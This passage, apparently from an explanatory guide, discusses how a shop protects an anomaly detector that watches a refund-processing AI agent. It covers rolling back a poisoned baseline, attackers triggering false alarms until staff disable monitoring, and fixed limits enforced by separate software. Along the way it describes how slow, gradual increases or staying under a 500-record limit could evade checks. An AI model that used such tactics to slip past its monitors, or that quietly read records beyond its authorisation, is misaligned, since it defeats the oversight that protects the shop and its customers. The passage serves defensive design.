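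If an update is bad, the shop can roll back to an earlier version of the baseline, but it needs to know when the problem began. After a slow attack, the last ten versions may all contain some poisoned data. If the shop has kept the original traces, it can instead remove the bad runs and rebuild the baseline, which preserves what the detector learned from the good ones. Both options take time and storage, and neither recovers money the agent has already paid out.

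Automatic rollback creates another risk, because an attacker could trigger false alarms to stop the detector from learning, or to annoy the staff until they switch it off. A rollback should therefore alert a person, who can decide whether to resume learning.

Finally, the shop can set written limits that learning cannot relax. Suppose the manager limits the refund agent to reading 500 records a day without approval. Separate software enforces this limit, and an action goes ahead only if both the learned policy and the written limit allow it. With the reads rising by 3 a day, the limit stops the agent on day 134, even if every earlier increase passed the moving-average check.

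This protection works only if neither the agent nor the learning system can edit the limit. It also won't detect a smaller theft, such as 400 records a day, so the shop still needs the baseline. If a recall requires the agent to read 600 records, customers will have to wait until the manager approves an exception.
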